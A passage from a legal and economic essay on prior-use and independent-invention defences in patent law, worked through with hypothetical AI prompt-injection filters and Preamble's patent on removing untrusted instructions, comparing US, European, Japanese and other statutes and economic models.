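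Lemley thinks the best explanation is that the defence is too weak to be worth pleading. The defendant needs to have started a year early. It has to show that its own use had every feature of the claim, whereas prior art that is merely close can still make a patent obvious. It may also be able to answer only some of the claims against it. He also argues that a company loses the defence if somebody buys the company, and that it can't move its process to a new site or expand.

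The statute is less restrictive than that. A company can sell the defence along with the whole business, or whole line of business, that the defence belongs to. The restriction on sites applies only to a buyer who acquired the defence in that way. Section 273 doesn't stop the original user from opening a second plant or renting a second data centre, and it expressly allows a larger volume of use. Lemley also gives *Dunnhumby* as an example of a sale defeating the defence, but the earlier user in that case was the buyer, and the ruling didn't take away its right to defend itself.

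If the legal limits are milder than Lemley describes, they explain less of the silence. Lawyers may believe that the defence is useless and not look into it, which is what the Klarquist guide recommends. A shortage of good evidence could be another reason, since few companies keep detailed records of a process they used ten years ago.

Lemley proposes two reforms. The defence should cover any use before the patent's effective filing date, not just use that began at least a year earlier. A company with the defence should also be free to run its business normally, including moving to new plants, hiring contractors and making small changes to its product. Original users already have much of this freedom, so the first reform would make more difference. In a field as young as AI security, often only a year separates the first working version of an idea from the first patent application on it.

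### The dates for Preamble's patent

Preamble's patent on removing untrusted instructions, first filed in May 2022, shows how hard the extra-year requirement is to meet. The cut-off date depends on whether the provisional applications support Preamble's current claims. If they don't, it depends on what the company made public in September 2022.

| Situation | Latest date for qualifying use |
|---|---|
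| The first provisional application supports the claim | 4 May 2021 |
| Neither provisional supports it, but Preamble's public release of 22 September 2022 described the claimed invention | 22 September 2021 |
| Neither provisional supports it, and the release described only the attack | 4 May 2022 |

Hardly any company could meet even the latest of these dates, so section 273 gives the AI industry as a whole almost no protection against this patent. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020 and kept a waiting list until November 2021. Few businesses had a product in 2021 that fed strangers' text into a language model, and fewer still had considered that the text might contain hidden hostile instructions.

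The defence could still protect an unusual company. Suppose an insurer launched an assistant for reading insurance claims on 1 March 2021. Its software tagged instructions by source, removed any that came from a customer's document, and did everything in claim 1 of Preamble's newer patent. The insurer beats the earliest cut-off by two months, but whether the defence protects it also depends on what it has done since.

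Suppose the insurer retrains its software every month. The claim describes steps, not particular model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so retrained software that carries out the same steps is probably the same subject matter or a permitted improvement. Claim 3 of the patent specifically covers giving trusted and untrusted text separate dictionaries of tokens. If the insurer adds that feature, the new version infringes an additional claim and the defence does not cover it. The insurer could go back to the old version if that version still runs and still stops attacks.

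A company whose defence covers only its 2021 design has a legal reason to leave known weaknesses unfixed. This is an awkward incentive for a safeguard, because attackers keep changing their methods.

If the insurer had offered its software as a hosted service, the sale of cleaned documents to other companies would count as a commercial transfer of a useful end result. It could take on more customers without losing the defence, and those customers should be safe using the documents. Selling copies for customers to run themselves is riskier, because each customer would be carrying out the patented method and the defence belongs to the company that used it first. A court might decide that selling the software used up Preamble's rights, but the statute refers to an end result of the process, and a copy of the program doesn't fit that description very well.

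Suppose that a start-up ran the software in 2021 and a large cloud company bought the start-up in 2025. If the start-up survives as a subsidiary, it can still use its own defence. If other courts follow *Dunnhumby*, the cloud company can't rely on that defence to roll the software out across its own products, because it had no connection with the start-up in 2021.

The cloud company could instead take over the start-up's entire business, and the defence would come with it. But the company could then use the software only at sites where it was already running before the purchase, or before the patent's filing date if that was later. Congress evidently had factories in mind. For a cloud service, a "site" could be one data centre or perhaps a group of them, and software often moves between data centres automatically. The buyer should get advice on this before the deal closes, because putting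 the software into use at more sites beforehand could increase the number of sites the defence covers afterwards.

A **nonprofit laboratory's** use counts as commercial if it is meant to benefit the public, so a research institute that ran the software for free in March 2021 would qualify. But the defence covers only continued, non-commercial use by and in the laboratory. If the institute starts charging banks for the service or sets up a company to sell it, the defence does not cover that work. People who run the institute's code at home cannot rely on the institute's defence, but they might not need one if the institute published the code before May 2022, because the publication would be prior art.

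Software still in testing is harder to judge. In the Hobie Cat case, the prototypes failed to qualify because they were missing features, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a complete prototype can qualify. A laboratory experiment on made-up prompts doesn't look like commercial use, but a trial with real customers looks much more like it, even if the company calls the product a beta.

Companies often test a filter in shadow mode, where it examines real prompts and records which ones it would have blocked, but lets everything through. Such testing is arguably an internal commercial use. But against a claim that requires blocking or removal, the defence fails for the same reason as it did for the kayaks, because the filter never carried out that step. A company that ran a filter in shadow mode until June 2021 and then switched on the removal step would miss Preamble's earliest cut-off by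 about a month.

The law makes one clear exception for testing. If regulators must check a product's safety or effectiveness before the company can market it, use during the review counts as commercial. This exception could cover a safeguard inside a medical AI device. Most AI safeguards don't go through such a review, and a voluntary test by a government institute probably doesn't qualify.

### Patents that began at a university

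However good its evidence of early use, a company can't plead section 273 if an institution of higher education or its technology-transfer organisation owned the invention, or had a right to it, when it was made. This exception applies no matter who owns the patent now, even if the owner is a firm that bought it from a university and does nothing with it except sue.

Universities had good reason to want this. They rarely run commercial processes, so the defence would seldom protect them, and any company that could plead it would not have to pay them for a licence.

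This is a serious gap for AI safety, because much of the research happens at universities. For example, Berkeley researchers developed StruQ. If the university had patented it, a company that had been using the same method privately for three years could not have relied on its prior use. The patents that the University of Tennessee Research Foundation is asserting against Anthropic would raise the same problem if they began at the university.

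The definition of a university comes from the Higher Education Act and covers accredited public or nonprofit institutions in the United States. The exception therefore seems not to cover a foreign university's American patent. KeeeX's technology came out of French public research, so an earlier user could probably still raise the section 273 defence against an American version of KeeeX's patent.

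This exception does not apply if federal money could not have paid for some activity needed to make the invention work. If the government could have funded all of that work but did not, the exception still applies and the defence is unavailable. Federal agencies fund research on AI security, so this limit on the exception is unlikely to help many developers of safeguards.

### When an earlier sale is worth more

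A company that sold its safeguard should look at prior art before it looks at section 273, partly because the university exception doesn't apply to prior art.

In *Definitive Holdings v. Powerteq*, which the Federal Circuit decided in 2026, Definitive accused Powerteq of infringing its patent, which had a priority date of 30 March 2001. Powerteq found that another company, Hypertech, had sold a product called the PP3 more than a year before that date, and that the PP3 had every feature of the claims Definitive relied on.

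IP Update's *Public use, even without explicit public disclosure, is patent bar under pre-AIA* reports that Definitive did not dispute the underlying facts but argued that the evidence was inadmissible. That evidence included the PP3's source code, testimony from a Hypertech representative and an expert's analysis of the code. The judge admitted all of it and held the patent invalid without a trial. The Federal Circuit upheld the result, although Hypertech had sold the product without explaining to the public how it worked.

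The court applied the older law, which required a sale to take place more than a year before the patent's filing date. The present law has no such requirement. *Powerteq* makes it more likely that courts will also accept a third party's sale under the present law, even if the code stayed secret, but it doesn't settle the question.

Suppose two companies finished the same filter in February 2022, three months before Preamble's first application. One sold copies to customers that month, while the other ran the filter secretly on its own servers. Both were nine months too late for the section 273 defence. The seller can probably still defeat a patent that covers the filter, but the secret user has no defence based on its own work and could have to stop using the filter.

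Sales also help against patents that claim slightly more than the earlier product did. If the old filter had all but one of the claimed features, and adding the last one was obvious, the sale could still invalidate the patent. Prior use of the same filter would not support the prior use defence.

### Records worth keeping

Under the old first-to-invent rule, courts required more than an inventor's word to prove the date of an invention. Lemley cites a ruling that gave little weight to an unwitnessed notebook, and a 2023 decision in which testimony and purchase orders for a prototype were enough to prove the date. Courts will probably look for similar support in a prior-use case because the standard of proof is high.

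A software developer should start with the code, keeping the complete history of each version that went into use, including its settings and the libraries it relied on. The dates in Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, aren't conclusive by themselves, because a programmer can set them to anything. Records held by an outside host are harder to dispute. A company can also calculate a hash of each release and have an independent service timestamp it, which proves that the files existed on that date without revealing their contents.

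Code alone may not show what an AI safeguard did. A classifier's behaviour depends on its weights, so a company that overwrites them every month will no longer have a program that behaves as it did in 2021. Keeping the old weights of a small classifier usually costs little. They are best stored with everything needed to run the system again, so that an expert can test whether it has each feature in the patent claim.

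A company that built its filter on somebody else's model has less control over whether a working copy survives, since AI providers regularly retire old models. It can keep the instructions it sent to the model, the version number, and sample inputs and outputs. These records won't be as convincing as a working copy, but they may be the only evidence left.

None of this shows commercial use of the filter. For that, the company needs dated deployment logs, server locations, and evidence that the filter served real customers. Invoices, contracts and reports of blocked attacks can help. The logs should cover the whole period up to the present, because the patent owner may argue that the company abandoned the use at some point. They should also distinguish shadow mode from actual blocking.

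A short description of each version, written by an engineer at the time, could make prior use much easier to prove. It should explain where text enters the system, how the filter identifies bad prompts, and what happens to them. The engineer doesn't need to know of any patent to write it. It also helps to note where the idea came from, in case the patent owner later claims that the company took it from them.

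The company may need these records for decades, because Preamble's newer patent could stay in force until May 2043 and American law lets an owner claim damages for infringement that occurred up to six years before it sues. A lawsuit filed in 2049 could therefore depend on what a filter did in the spring of 2021.

By then the engineers may have left. Logs of customers' prompts also raise privacy problems, and the law may require the company to delete them much sooner. The company can usually keep the code, the weights and a daily count of blocked prompts without keeping the prompts.

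## Prior-use rights in other countries

Most countries set a later deadline for prior use than the United States does. Their laws protect a company that began using an invention before someone else filed for a patent on it, even if only the day before. WIPO's *Exceptions and Limitations to Patent Rights* (2013) lists 69 patent systems with a prior-use exception of some kind.

Suppose the firm with the chatbot had switched on its filter in December 2023, six months before its rival's filing date in June 2024. It would have no prior-use defence in the United States, where use must start at least a year before the filing date. It could have one in Germany, Britain or Japan, but only if it had used the filter in that country or was about to do so.

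### Seven statutes compared

| Country and provision | What the earlier user must have done in that country | Cut-off | Room to expand | Room to change the product | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, Patents Act 1977, section 64 | Used the invention, or made effective and serious preparations | Filing date | No stated limit | Must stay the same in substance | With that part of the business |
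| Germany, Patent Act, section 12 | Used it, or made the necessary arrangements | Filing date | Any volume, for its own business | Obvious changes, but no further into what the patent covers | Only with the business |
| France, Intellectual Property Code, L613-7 | Possessed the invention | Filing date | Any volume | Equivalent versions | Only with the business or the relevant part |
| Japan, Patent Act, Article 79 | Used it, or prepared to | Filing date | Within the same business purpose | Changes that keep the same technical idea | With the business, by succession, or with the patent owner's consent |
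| China, Patent Law, Article 75 | Made the product, used the process, or made the necessary preparations | Filing date | Up to existing or prepared capacity | Little: same product or process | Only with the original business |
| Canada, Patent Act, section 56 | Did the act, or made serious and effective preparations | Filing date of each claim | No stated limit | Must remain the "same act", with some leeway | With the business or the relevant part |
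| Australia, Patents Act 1990, section 119 | Was exploiting it, or had taken definite steps to | Immediately before the filing date of each claim | No stated limit | No stated limit | Can be assigned but not licensed |

The Chinese provision was Article 69 until an amendment renumbered it in 2021. It lets the earlier user continue only within the "original scope", which China's highest court has measured by what the user's existing equipment and completed preparations could produce. That measure works for a factory, but a firm that rents more servers whenever traffic grows would have to argue about its capacity in June 2024.

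Canada's parliament rewrote section 56 of the Patent Act in 2018. The older text protected people who had bought, built or acquired what the patent claimed, so it applied poorly to services.

The British provision, *Right to continue use begun before priority date*, also protects customers. Anyone who gets a product from the earlier user can treat it as if the patent owner had sold it. But the earlier user can't license others to use the invention themselves. This probably doesn't stop a vendor from supplying its own filter under an ordinary software licence, though a patent owner might argue that it does.

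German law suits cloud software unusually well because it lets the earlier user of an invention use it "in the workshops of others". Group B+'s *Paper of Prior User Rights* (2016), a comparison by nine patent offices, reports that German courts allow an earlier user to contract out the work if it keeps control of how and how much the invention is used. A firm that moves its filter from its own machines to a rented data centre in Frankfurt should therefore keep its prior-use right.

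Germany grants a prior-use right only to an earlier user that acted in its own interest, so a software house that builds a filter solely for a bank may get no right of its own.

All these countries deny the right to anyone who stole the invention, but they disagree about people who learned of it honestly from the eventual patent owner. France and Germany can protect them, while Japan and South Korea require the knowledge to have come from someone else. If a start-up describes its unpatented filter at a conference and a listener builds one before the start-up files for a patent, the listener may have a right in Germany but not in Japan. Under German law, if the inventor reserves its rights when it tells others, anything they do in the next six months doesn't count towards a prior-use right.

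Only the United States, among the countries in the Group B+ comparison, excludes patents that began at a university from the prior-use defence. A company that had used StruQ's method in Germany before Berkeley applied for a patent there could rely on its prior use. The paper also cites a survey in which more than 80 percent of respondents in each of Japan, Europe and the United States opposed exceptions that depend on who owns the patent.

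### Possession, preparation and the decision to launch

French law requires the least of the earlier user. It protects anyone who possessed the invention in good faith on French territory by the filing date, according to French Business Law's text of *Article L613-7 of the French Intellectual Property Code*. A laboratory in Paris that had built a complete filter but never deployed it could qualify.

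French courts have differed on what a prior possessor must prove. A Paris appeal court held in 2015 that the possessor needn't prove any use of the invention, or even serious preparations for it, but in a 1966 case the court required the possessor to have been able to start using it without delay. The possessor's knowledge must cover every element of the patent claim. Kluwer Patent Blog's *Valorom v Urba Waste Vauche* (2015) reports a Paris ruling that implementation plans did not prove possession.

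A French developer can get dated proof cheaply by making a confidential deposit, known as a Soleau envelope, with the national patent office. The deposit should describe how the whole filter works, because a general description of its purpose would prove little.

The nine offices, including the French one, agreed that possession alone should not create a right under a harmonised law. Some participants pointed out that evidence that satisfies a French court would often also show serious preparations, so France and its neighbours may differ less in practice than in their statutes.

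In the other six countries, a company that hadn't started using its filter usually needs to show that it had decided to use it. German courts ask whether the company's preparations made commercial use possible, whether it had definitely decided on that use, and whether it meant to start in the immediate future. Japan's Supreme Court set a similar test in a 1986 case about a steel furnace. The user must have intended to start immediately and shown that intention in a way others could recognise.

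Trials with customers may not be enough to establish a prior-use right. In *Lubrizol v Esso*, a British dispute about oil additives, Esso had imported small samples and tested them with two customers, but hadn't decided whether to manufacture the product in Britain. According to WIPO, the Court of Appeal considered these preparations serious but not "effective". An Australian court likewise ruled in 2001 that a company still considering alternatives had not taken definite steps.

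A filter in shadow mode examines real prompts without blocking any. In Germany, running one probably doesn't create a prior-use right if the company is still testing whether the filter is worth launching, but probably does if it has already set a launch date and is only adjusting the threshold. The American defence doesn't cover preparations.

Kodak lost a prior-use argument against Fujifilm at the Unified Patent Court in April 2025 because, according to Mondaq, it had too little evidence that it had made a final business decision before the cut-off date. A dated record of the decision to launch a tool can therefore be as useful as the tool's code. The Unified Patent Court (2025) also ruled that a defendant has to present its prior-use facts in its first defence brief, which is normally due three months after the patent owner serves the lawsuit.

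### How far a safeguard can change

AI safeguards soon stop working unless they are updated, so the right to modify them matters more than it does for most industrial processes. The leading German ruling on this is the Federal Court of Justice's *Biegevorrichtung* ("bending device"). According to Germany's submission to WIPO, an earlier user may not develop its device further if doing so goes beyond the previous use and intrudes on the patented invention.

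Group B+ explain that, in practice, German courts let a prior user make changes that would be obvious to an ordinary specialist, as well as changes that the patent doesn't contain. The user can't take an improvement from the patent itself. There is no limit on volume. A company that already made the product may start selling it, but one that only imported it can't start making it.

In the British case *Lubrizol v Esso*, the trial judge, Robin Jacob, held that the later activity needn't be identical to the earlier one, because a right limited to identical activity would be almost worthless. The user can carry on with what it was doing in substance. Which differences matter depends largely on the judge's impression, and software developers have no British ruling about a filter to compare their own case with.

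Under Japan's furnace ruling, the prior-use right covers the technical idea behind the earlier product, so the user can change the product as long as it still embodies the same invention. If the earlier product used only part of what the patent covers, the right extends only to that part.

Canadian judges can compare the old and new versions of a product against each patent claim. In *Kobold v NCS Multistage* (2021), a case about oil-well equipment, the Federal Court asked whether both versions infringed the same claims. If they do, the changes don't matter, but the right doesn't cover any additional claim that the new version infringes. A developer can apply this test more easily than the British one, because it can check an upgrade against the claims before releasing it.

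### Article 28: one court, separate national rights

The Unified Patent Court can ban a product in many European countries at once, but no single prior-use right covers them all. Under Article 28 of the court's founding agreement, someone who would have had a prior-use right against a national patent in a member state has the same right in that state against a European patent. The European Patent Office's *Right based on prior use of the invention* reproduces the article, which limits the right to "that Contracting Member State".

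Kaldewei sued its competitor Bette, a German maker of shower trays, over trays resting on strips of rigid foam. According to EPLAW, Bette said it had possessed the invention in Germany since September 2016, six months before the patent's priority date of 13 March 2017, and argued that a prior-use right arising in one member state should apply in the others too.

Kaldewei had sued over sales in Austria, Belgium, Denmark, France, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, but not in Germany. The Unified Patent Court (2024) ruled against Bette, holding that it needed a separate right in each of the seven countries, under that country's own conditions, and had offered evidence only about Germany. The judges acknowledged that some scholars consider Article 28 out of place in a unified system, but replied that its wording is clear and that a right covering the whole European Union could weaken European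 patents.

A unitary patent is a single right that the European Patent Office grants for a group of EU countries. To rely on prior use against such a patent in France, a company still has to prove possession on French territory, as SFORL's *Contrefaçon et possession personnelle antérieure* (2024) explains.

A defendant, Vibrantz, did succeed at the court's Munich division in October 2025. Vibrantz makes silver pastes that join electronic components when heated. Its competitor Heraeus had a patent on using such pastes, with a priority date of 3 November 2014. The claim required the density of the silver particles multiplied by their surface area per gram to fall within a certain range.

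Heraeus argued that Vibrantz's staff couldn't have possessed the invention because they had never treated those two properties as important. The Unified Patent Court (2025) rejected this. The staff hadn't calculated the figure, but the silver flakes they chose inevitably fell within the range, and they knew that the pastes bonded components firmly, so they could repeat the result at will. Vibrantz proved this with data sheets, batch production records and written statements from employees.

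The court applied the German *Desmopressin* decision of 2012. Kluwer Patent Blog's *I used it first, don't ask me why* (2012) reports that an earlier user doesn't have to know an invention's technical effects if the user's product has every feature of the claim. But a few specimens that had those features by accident wouldn't be enough.

Vibrantz's prior-use right covered only Germany, but it also helped Vibrantz in other countries. Heraeus had no evidence of particular infringing acts in France, Italy or Romania, so it argued that infringement in Germany created a risk of infringement elsewhere in the EU's single market. The judges rejected this argument because Vibrantz's acts in Germany were lawful and so created no such risk. Proof of sales in France could have led to a different result there. Stenbock-Fermor (2026) warns in *Prior use infringement defence at the LD Munich* that one case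 can end differently from country to country.

The court didn't decide how far Vibrantz could change its recipe, because the pastes Heraeus complained about were close enough to the old ones. Heraeus appealed in December 2025, and the appeal was still in its written phase in March 2026, according to GreyB's *Heraeus Electronics vs. Vibrantz*.

### Servers in one country, users in many

The location of a filter is less obvious than that of a shower tray or silver paste, because the filter may run in Munich while the person typing the prompt is in London, Paris or Tokyo. Courts have sometimes found infringement where the user is. In *Menashe v William Hill* (2002), the English Court of Appeal held that a betting company could infringe a British patent even though its main computer was abroad, because customers used the system in Britain. In March 2025, Japan's Supreme Court upheld a finding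 that the video company FC2 had infringed Japanese patents from servers in the United States.

These rulings make it riskier to run a service across borders, but they may also help an earlier user. If screening a Londoner's prompt from Munich would infringe a British patent today, doing so before the filing date should count as earlier use in Britain. Section 64 supports this argument because it protects an act in the United Kingdom that would have infringed the patent had it been in force. The nine offices in the Group B+ comparison also agreed that the acts that create the right should match the acts that infringe.

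No published ruling appears to have applied this argument to a prompt filter. The argument is also weak in France, where the right depends on possession of the invention. A user in Paris whose prompt is blocked doesn't learn how the filter works, so serving French users from Munich may give the firm no French right. The firm would have much better evidence of possession if an engineer in a Paris office had the complete design before the filing date.

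The position in Japan is clearer for downloadable filters. WIPO notes that Japanese law treats supplying a program over a telecommunications line as using a product invention. A vendor that was supplying its filter to customers in Japan before the rival filed therefore has a good argument that it was using the invention there.

A developer should therefore record which countries its servers and early users were in. Daily user totals by country would usually be enough.

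### A filter deployed six months before the rival filed

Suppose the firm started running its filter in Munich on 1 December 2023, with customers in Germany, Britain and France. The rival filed on 1 June 2024 and later obtained patents in all three countries. Claim 1 covers a classifier that scores each prompt and blocks those above a threshold. Claim 2 adds another classifier for a different type of attack. The original filter did everything in claim 1 but lacked the additional classifier in claim 2. The firm has retrained the filter every month and added a second classifier in 2025.

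In Germany, the firm's six months of use are enough to protect the original filter. Monthly retraining should be safe too, since the new weights carry out the same steps and retraining is obvious. Adding the second classifier is risky because it brings the filter within claim 2, and riskier still if the firm got the idea from the rival's patent. The firm could argue that anyone would have thought of adding it, but *Biegevorrichtung* makes it unwise to rely on that argument. The firm could remove the second classifier and return to the protected version, but this would reduce security somewhat.

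The British right depends on whether the firm's service to British customers counts as use in Britain. If it does, the right probably covers the retrained filter as the same activity in substance. A judge might see the second classifier as routine maintenance against new attacks, or as a different way of detecting them.

In France, the firm probably has no prior-use right unless somebody there possessed the whole design by June 2024. If the rival sues over France alone, an injunction could stop the firm from running the filter for its French customers but not for its German ones. The firm might then have to give French users a weaker filter, unless it can get a licence, design around the claim or prove the patent invalid.

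| Country, if the firm had also used the filter there from December 2023 | Monthly retraining | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No defence: six months too late | No defence |
| Japan | Probably covered | Doubtful: the old filter used only part of the patented invention |
| China | Probably covered, within the original capacity | Doubtful |
| Canada | Covered if it infringes the same claims as before | Not covered against claim 2 |
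| Australia | Probably covered | Arguable, as the statute sets no express limit |

Retraining is harder to defend if the patent claims a result instead of a procedure. A claim might, for example, cover a filter that blocks at least 99 percent of a standard set of attacks while wrongly blocking fewer than 1 percent of harmless prompts. Perhaps two of the six versions that the firm ran before June 2024 met both thresholds.

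In *Heraeus*, the choice of silver flakes guaranteed the result. If the firm's training method reliably produced filters within the claimed range, it could make the same argument, even if nobody had measured the percentages. If two of six versions fell within the range by luck, they would look more like the accidental specimens that German law excludes. The firm would need the old weights for testing and the old training code to show that it could have repeated the result.

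Japanese courts may also require the prior user to have had the same technical idea as the patented invention. In 2018, Japan's Intellectual Property High Court refused a prior-use right to a drug company whose tablets had a water content within the range claimed by a patent. The court found that the company didn't have the same idea because it had not been trying to keep the water content within that range. A prior-use defence could fail in Japan for the same reason if a filter met the claimed percentages without anybody aiming for them.

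### How often these rights reach a judgment

The American patent office compared other countries' experience with prior-use rights in a January 2012 report to Congress. It counted 90 judgments on prior use in Japan and 11 each in France and the United Kingdom. For Germany, it had only an estimate that the issue came up in 2 to 5 percent of cases.

The German share may represent the most cases. German courts were receiving roughly a thousand patent infringement suits a year at the time, so 2 to 5 percent would be about 20 to 50 cases a year. Even the 11 British judgments outnumber the four substantive American rulings that Lemley found, although the British right has existed for much longer.

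The counts don't measure how often prior use protects a company, because they leave out disputes that end before a judgment. A patent owner may withdraw its letter or accept a small payment after receiving convincing deployment logs, or may never sue a company it knows started early. The counts also don't show how often the earlier user won, or whether prior use decided the case when the court also found the patent invalid.

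They are also old. The report predates prompt filters by about a decade, and it came out before the Unified Patent Court opened in June 2023. The companies in the later European rulings made physical products and could produce drawings, samples or batch records from years earlier. A developer that overwrites its models may not have comparable evidence.

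## The economic case for and against protecting independent inventors

Prior-use rights protect only those who started before someone else's filing date. Some economists and lawyers want patent law to go further and protect anyone who makes an invention independently, even if someone else made it first. They argue that society often pays more for an invention than it needs to. Critics reply that weaker patents could mean that some inventions are never made.

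### How the threat of a rival lowers the price

Maurer and Scotchmer (1998), in *The Independent-Invention Defense in Intellectual Property*, modelled a market in which independent invention is a defence to patent infringement. One firm already holds a patent, and other firms can sell the same product if they pay to invent it themselves.

Suppose a firm sells a prompt-screening service that costs nothing to run. The price is P = 1 - Q, where P is in dollars and Q is the number of units sold, in hundreds of millions. Nobody buys at $1, and each extra million units sold lowers the price by a cent.

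A monopolist that sells Q hundred million units at a price of 1 - Q dollars earns Q(1 - Q) hundred million dollars. This is greatest when Q is 1/2, so it sells 50 million units at 50 cents each and earns $25 million. If two firms compete, a firm that sells q while its rival sells r earns q(1 - q - r), so its best choice is q = (1 - r)/2. Both firms make their best choice only when each sells 1/3. The price then falls to about 33 cents, and each firm earns 1/9, or about $11.1 million.

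Under present law, the patent owner can keep the rival out and earn $25 million. With the defence, the rival will enter if inventing the service costs it less than the $11.1 million it would earn. If the cost is $15 million, the rival stays out and the patent owner still earns $25 million.

If inventing the service independently costs $9 million, the owner has to discourage others from doing so. Maurer and Scotchmer suggest it will license the invention to make the market less attractive. Suppose it licenses one firm, which pays it 20 cents for each unit sold. According to their formulas, the price drops to 40 cents, the owner sells 40 million units and the licensee sells 20 million. If another firm then invented the service and entered, the price would fall to 30 cents. The newcomer would sell 30 million units and earn $9 million, which only covers what it spent on inventing, so it has no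 reason to enter.

The owner collects $16 million from its own sales, $4 million in royalties and up to $4 million as a fixed fee, for a total of up to $24 million. That maximum is only $1 million less than a monopolist would earn. Buyers are $5.5 million better off than under a monopoly, and nobody has spent money inventing the same thing twice.

The price falls only because more rivals could enter. If there were only one rival, the patent owner could grant it a licence on terms that kept the price high. *The independent invention defence in a Cournot duopoly model*, by Ottoz and Cugno, analyses the single-rival case separately.

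### When rediscovery is too cheap

The owner also has to recover what it spent on the invention. If that was $18 million, the $24 million is enough. But if a rival could rediscover the method for $1 million, one licensee would no longer be enough to keep others out. The owner would need seven licensees, with no royalty per unit, and the price would fall to 11 cents. The owner would then collect about $9.9 million, so a firm that foresaw this would not spend the $18 million.

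The published version of Maurer and Scotchmer (2002) therefore limits its conclusion to markets where independent invention costs a rival at least half as much as it cost the first inventor. The example shows why half is enough. Suppose the patent owner charges only fixed fees and licenses just enough firms to deter entry. Each firm then earns more than a newcomer's cost of inventing, because otherwise fewer licences would have been enough. There are at least two firms, and the owner collects all their profits, so it gets more than twice the rival's cost, which covers its own cost of inventing.

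Copying an invention usually costs far less than half as much as developing it, so the defence has to exclude copying. Maurer and Scotchmer suggest that firms could prove independence with "clean rooms", where engineers work without access to the patent or other forbidden information. They also consider keeping patents sealed until expiry.

Vermont (2006), in *Independent Invention as a Defense to Patent Infringement*, doubts that this model describes most patented products. People who learn that an invention exists usually also learn how it works, from the patent or from the product itself. Vermont thinks the model describes trade secrets instead.

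The defence also affects firms that start work at the same time. Suppose inventing costs each firm $5 million and the patent earns its owner $25 million. Under present law, five firms will race for the patent, since each has a one-in-five chance of winning it and so expects to break even. Together they spend $25 million on something one firm could have produced for $5 million.

With the defence, every firm that completes the invention can sell it. Three competitors would earn $6.25 million each, but four would earn $4 million each, so three enter. Total spending falls to $15 million and the price halves to 25 cents. Maurer and Scotchmer acknowledge that their model ignores time. If bigger rewards bring inventions sooner, the defence could delay them.

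### What a second inventor reveals

Inventors often arrive at the same idea independently at about the same time. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, notes that Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers on the telephone on the same day. Vermont cites a 1974 survey in which 46 percent of researchers believed that somebody had beaten them to a result once or twice in their careers, and another 16 percent believed this had happened at least three times.

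Shapiro (2005) argues in *Prior User Rights* that patents reward inventions too generously when more than one person makes them independently. Every patent lasts equally long, whatever the invention cost to develop. Inventions that promise large profits for little work attract the most inventors, so they are the most likely to be invented twice. A second independent discovery is therefore evidence that a smaller reward would have been enough to bring about the invention.

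The reduction in the expected reward for inventing can be small. Suppose two firms both invent the screening service. If the firm that loses the patent has no right to use the invention, each firm has an even chance of earning $25 million, so each expects $12.5 million. If both can use it, each earns $11.1 million. The expected reward falls by about a ninth, while the combined gain to buyers and sellers rises from $37.5 million to $44.4 million, before subtracting the cost of inventing.

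Shapiro's test compares the value lost through high prices with the profit that inventors receive. In this market, a monopoly causes 50 cents of lost value for each dollar of profit, and two competitors cause 25 cents. Competition between the inventors therefore rewards them with less lost value per dollar of profit. If their profits are too low, lawmakers could make patents last longer.

Shapiro treats the two inventions as simultaneous, so the model does not distinguish a prior-use right from a general defence for independent inventors. With the defence, firms in the model also choose less similar research projects, because finishing at the same time is less rewarding.

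Shapiro worries mainly about secrecy, since inventors who can safely keep using an invention have less reason to patent and publish it. But he doubts that engineers learn much from patents when their employers tell them not to read any.

### Vermont's narrower defence

Vermont would protect independent inventors only if they had a working invention before receiving notice of someone else's. A letter explaining how to make the invention would count as notice. A published patent application or an article in a mainstream journal would also count, even if the later inventor never saw it, but a description posted for a week on an obscure website would not.

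The defence would encourage the first inventor to publish quickly. If every first inventor published immediately, the defence would rarely protect anyone, as Vermont concedes. But trailing firms would learn sooner that they had lost the race and could stop spending on it.

Weaker protection can even leave an inventor better off. In one of Vermont's examples, an invention costs $500,000 to develop and brings in $4 million. The profit attracts a rival, and the race raises each firm's costs to $1.5 million. Each has an even chance of winning, so its expected profit is $500,000. If weaker protection cut the revenue to $2 million and the rival stayed away, the remaining inventor would spend $500,000 and make a profit of $1.5 million.

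Vermont's proposal would probably not help the firm that switched on its secret chatbot filter in February 2023. He wants to discourage secrecy, so he would deny the defence to a first inventor who kept the invention as a trade secret. A developer who independently built the same filter in early 2025 could qualify if the rival had told nobody about its June 2024 application and the patent office had not yet published it. A prior-use right instead protects the 2023 firm but not the 2025 developer.

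### The case against a general defence

Lemley's *Should patent infringement require proof of copying?* (2007) is a sympathetic reply to Vermont. Lemley agrees that the defence would deal with firms that only sue, and that few engineers would fake evidence of independent invention. But he argues that the aeroplane, the laser and many other important inventions each had several independent inventors, so society could lose a great deal if Vermont is wrong about incentives.

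Lemley accepts Vermont's reasoning when the main obstacle is uncertainty about whether the research will work, but is less convinced when it is cost. A company might know that it can develop a drug for $500 million but hesitate if an independent inventor could then share the market.

The defence deters more inventions the harder the two inventors would compete. Suppose a firm in the screening market sees an even chance that a rival will also finish. It expects to earn $18.75 million without the defence and about $18.1 million with it, so the defence deters only inventions that cost between those amounts. But if two sellers of identical services would cut their prices to almost nothing, the firm's expected reward with the defence drops to $12.5 million, and many more inventions are at risk.

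Lemley suggested considering milder reforms, including prior-use rights and limits on injunctions. In *The Angel is in the Big Picture* (2007), Vermont conceded that two of Lemley's three reservations were more or less valid and that two of his four alternatives were workable.

The law professor Robert Merges defends strict liability against what he describes as a consensus in favour of an independent-invention defence (Merges 2014). He argues that ideas spread through an industry by many routes, so a patent owner may be unable to prove where a defendant got one. He returned to the subject in *A Few Kind Words for Absolute Liability in Patent Law* (2016).

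Merges (2024) adds in *Patent Infringement, Private Law, and Liability Standards* that if liability depended on negligence, engineers would share less with each other to avoid being blamed for what they knew. He also thinks it fair to hold expert sellers of technology to what he calls a very high duty of care. Strict liability has a similar drawback, though, since companies already tell engineers not to read patents. Merges (2025) would keep strict liability but let courts adjust what an owner recovers, using traditional principles of restitution, the law on giving up unjust gains.

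### How often defendants are accused of copying

Cotropia and Lemley's *Copying in Patent Law* (2008), a draft of an article published the next year, provides the main evidence on who gets sued. They collected 200 complaints, the documents that start lawsuits, half from Delaware and half from eastern Texas. The complaints date from January 2000 to May 2007, and 193 were usable.

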